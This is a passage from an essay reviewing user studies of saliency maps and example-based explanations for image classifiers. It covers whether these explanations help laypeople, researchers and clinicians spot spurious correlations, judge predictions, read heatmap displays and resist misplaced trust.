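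The husky task was also made easier because the background filled much of every picture and people could compare many examples. An overseer who has only X-rays without markers will never see a marker highlighted. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* imitates this situation by measuring whether explanations give cause for concern when the signal is absent. People's success in noticing the snow doesn't show that they would pass this harder test. Colin and colleagues also describe a study that asked people to identify the attributes that biased a classifier of artificial images. None of the explanations in that study helped, although they were examples of concepts and altered images, not heatmaps.

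### Judging whether a prediction is right

A clinician with a flagged X-ray usually wants to know whether the patient has pneumonia. A map can accurately show how the classifier works and still be of little use in answering that question, which is about the patient rather than the classifier.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople to accept or reject a classifier's label for a photograph. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some people also saw a saliency map, and others saw three similar training photographs from the category that the classifier had chosen. About half of the participants judged everyday categories and the rest judged dog breeds. These are the average percentages of correct decisions:

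| Additional help | Everyday categories | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation, which looks for the pixels that best preserve the score | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

For everyday categories, people did best with the similar photographs, and the differences between the maps were not significant. For dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or the similar photographs than with no additional help.

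The researchers had chosen the images so that a third had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial examples, which also had wrong labels. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have been right about 67 per cent of the time. None of the groups judging dog breeds did that well, though participants had no way to know the proportions.

The results are more favourable to the maps when one leaves out adversarial images and weights the rest by how often each kind occurs in the original collection. For everyday categories, a simple rule that accepts any label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8 per cent of the time, people who saw only the confidence 84.8 per cent, and people with maps up to 88.8 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement over the simple rule to the maps. But one of the groups that improved saw maps from a program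 that ignores the classifier, so the gain isn't evidence that people learned anything about how the classifier works. Pointing out the main object may have made them look more carefully, and the people with object maps also tended to reject more labels than others.

For dog breeds, people who saw maps and people who saw only the confidence both did worse than the simple rule. Only people who saw similar photographs did better, with 82.9 per cent against 81.1 for the rule. Laypeople apparently knew too little about dogs to improve on the classifier, and they couldn't get that knowledge from a heatmap.

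The similar photographs helped for a different reason. In one example, the classifier had called a bird a lorikeet. The three training photographs showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacked, so people could see that the label was wrong. In Floridi's terms, the photographs gave them a second route to the answer, while the heatmap only described the classifier's route. A clinician might likewise learn more from confirmed cases that resemble her patient's X-ray than from a map of that X-ray, but she would have to be able to see how those cases differed from it. When a dog's true breed and the classifier's choice looked almost identical, similar photographs encouraged people to accept the wrong label.

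Eleven machine-learning researchers did a version of the everyday task. The five shown Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68 per cent of the time, and the six shown similar photographs were right 77 per cent of the time. The groups are too small to establish the size of the difference, but the result does not support the idea that experts can see things in heatmaps that laypeople miss.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether common automatic scores predict how well people do. These scores measure how closely a map's bright area matches a hand-drawn box around the object. For Grad-CAM and everyday categories, their correlation with people's accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.22, and in the other cases it was close to zero. A developer who picks the method with the best score may therefore not pick the one that helps users most. These scores measure plausibility, so their failure is separate from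 the failure of faithfulness measures that Colin and colleagues reported.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people four possible predictions for one image, each with its explanation, and asked which prediction was right. They replaced the category names with neutral options so that people had to use the explanations and not their own knowledge. The full study had nearly 1,000 participants and tested two methods that produce heatmaps and two that match parts of the image to patches from training photographs. Accuracy on the four-way choice was as low as about 40 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

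Choosing between the four maps is hard if they look as alike as Rudin's maps for the husky and the flute. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises other parts of HIVE, arguing that people give unreliable ratings when they have to put fine-grained numbers on vague concepts, and that HIVE hides information that the patch-matching models use. The objection about ratings is weaker against the four-way choice, because that task has a right answer.

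### How the drawing changes the reading

How a company draws the scores affects what the overseer sees. Suppose the marker scores 0.8, the left lung 0.6 and the background 0.3. If the program paints everything above 0.7, she sees only the marker, while a threshold of 0.5 adds the lung. On a continuous colour scale from 0 to 1, the lung's colour is 60 per cent of the way up. On a scale from 0.5 to 0.8, it is only a third of the way up, and the lung looks unimportant.

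*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) tested three ways of drawing Grad-CAM maps with 90 people: a mask with a single threshold, contour lines like those on a hiking map, and an ordinary heatmap. Each participant saw only one style. In each of 60 rounds, they looked at nine versions of the same map, with different thresholds or colour ranges, and selected those that captured a given object well.

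Whether a map was drawn as contours, a heatmap or a mask made little difference when it matched the object poorly. As the match improved, people accepted more of the contour and heatmap versions than of the masks. For one polar bear, a participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, while another accepted only three of the nine masks. The first could treat the fainter areas of a heatmap as less important, but the second saw two separate patches because the bear's waist had fallen below the mask's threshold.

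People were also more tolerant of maps that covered too much than too little. On average they accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map spilled over the object's edges, and 2.4 when it left part of the object out. This preference was strongest for heatmaps and contours. A broad patch that covers a lung and the area around it may therefore look acceptable to the overseer, even if the classifier depends on something at the edge of the patch.

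For heatmaps, the lowest score that still gets a colour influenced people's choices more than the highest. Zhao and colleagues recommend that designers take such effects into account, and built a tool that predicts how people will respond to a given setting. Participants judged whether a map fits an object, so the experiment tested what they see in the map, not what they conclude about the classifier. It also used only one colour scale, from dark red to bright yellow.

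In this study, the photographs appeared beside the maps. Many products instead lay a translucent map over the image, which mixes the two. If each contributes half of the displayed brightness, a score of 0.4 appears as a brightness of 0.7 over a white marker on an X-ray, but 0.2 over the black background. An overseer could mistake this difference in the X-ray for a difference in the scores. She can avoid this by asking for the map on its own, with its colour key.

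### Confirmation bias and trust

People tend to accept evidence that agrees with what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that this bias can lead people to mistake a plausible saliency map for a faithful one.

Kim and colleagues showed people one prediction at a time with its explanation and asked how confident they were in the prediction. Participants found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. They also said they would give up a model with explanations only if one without explanations was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate. Their results on the four-way choice make it doubtful that the explanations helped them catch enough errors to justify this preference.

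Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar pattern with adversarial pictures of dogs. Showing people a heatmap or similar photographs tended to make them agree with the classifier's wrong label. They cite a text-based study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept a program's decision whether or not it was correct. This would usually help someone overseeing a classifier that is mostly right, but it would also make them less likely to stop the classifier when it is wrong.

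The format of the task can make people less likely to accept wrong predictions. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a paper on software for sleep medicine, Buçinca and colleagues found that people often followed wrong suggestions unless the program made them stop and think first. HIVE's four-way choice has a similar purpose, because participants see four conflicting predictions and cannot agree with all of them.

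Favourable opinions are weak evidence that a display works. In *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms*, Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine people at a Brazilian telemedicine company about software that flags unusable heart recordings. All nine found saliency maps useful, and almost all considered them the best option for the technicians who make the recordings. One said that "the less information, the better". Some also worried that doctors already leave too much to AI. The interviews establish only that staff would be willing to use the maps. The company needs to know whether the maps lead to better recordings, and the researchers planned a long-term study of that question.

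### Clinicians

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a system for kidney medicine and obstetrics with nine senior and seven junior clinicians. The system shows how much each feature of a patient's record contributed to a prediction. With its help, the clinicians became significantly more confident in their decisions but not significantly more accurate. They trusted the system more when the important features matched what they knew about the disease. Judging the system this way has the same weakness as judging a heatmap by whether it highlights the lungs. The system uses tables of data, so image heatmaps may have a different effect.

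Saliency maps can also lead radiologists to distrust a model. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists looked at saliency maps for a model that detects a muscle disease. They complained that the highlights were "very broad and generic", fell on the wrong places and had misaligned colour scales. Five said they distrusted the model completely, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Their distrust may have been justified, but the maps alone can't show whether it was, because a map can look wrong even when it accurately reflects how the model works.

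Explanations have helped some clinicians. The paper on sleep medicine reports a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues, in which explanations based on features of the individual image made radiologists more accurate than explanations based on typical examples did. Nguyen and colleagues found the reverse with laypeople and photographs. Radiologists already know what disease looks like, so they may gain more from a hint about where to look than from further examples. The radiologists also became more willing to follow the program's advice, mostly without realising it. The same paper describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit.

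*Co-Annotator* (2026) suggests how a display might fit into clinical work. It describes software that guides doctors training in eye disease through scans for macular degeneration. The trainees accepted heatmaps best as occasional suggestions. One asked for only "2 or 3 main points of interest", with a reason for each, and three of four considered a confidence score the most helpful addition. They switched off guidance that interrupted them while they were making sense of a scan. Their accuracy stayed about the same with the software. After using one form of guidance, they made 4.4 correct diagnoses a minute instead of 2.9, but with so few doctors this difference could be due to chance.

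None of these experiments recruited auditors or regulators. The participants shown huskies and wolves came closest to an auditor's task, because they had to predict how a classifier would treat new images. Researchers could give real auditors a medical classifier with a planted fault, let half of them use saliency maps while the other half spend the same time testing the classifier on altered images, and count how many in each group reject it.
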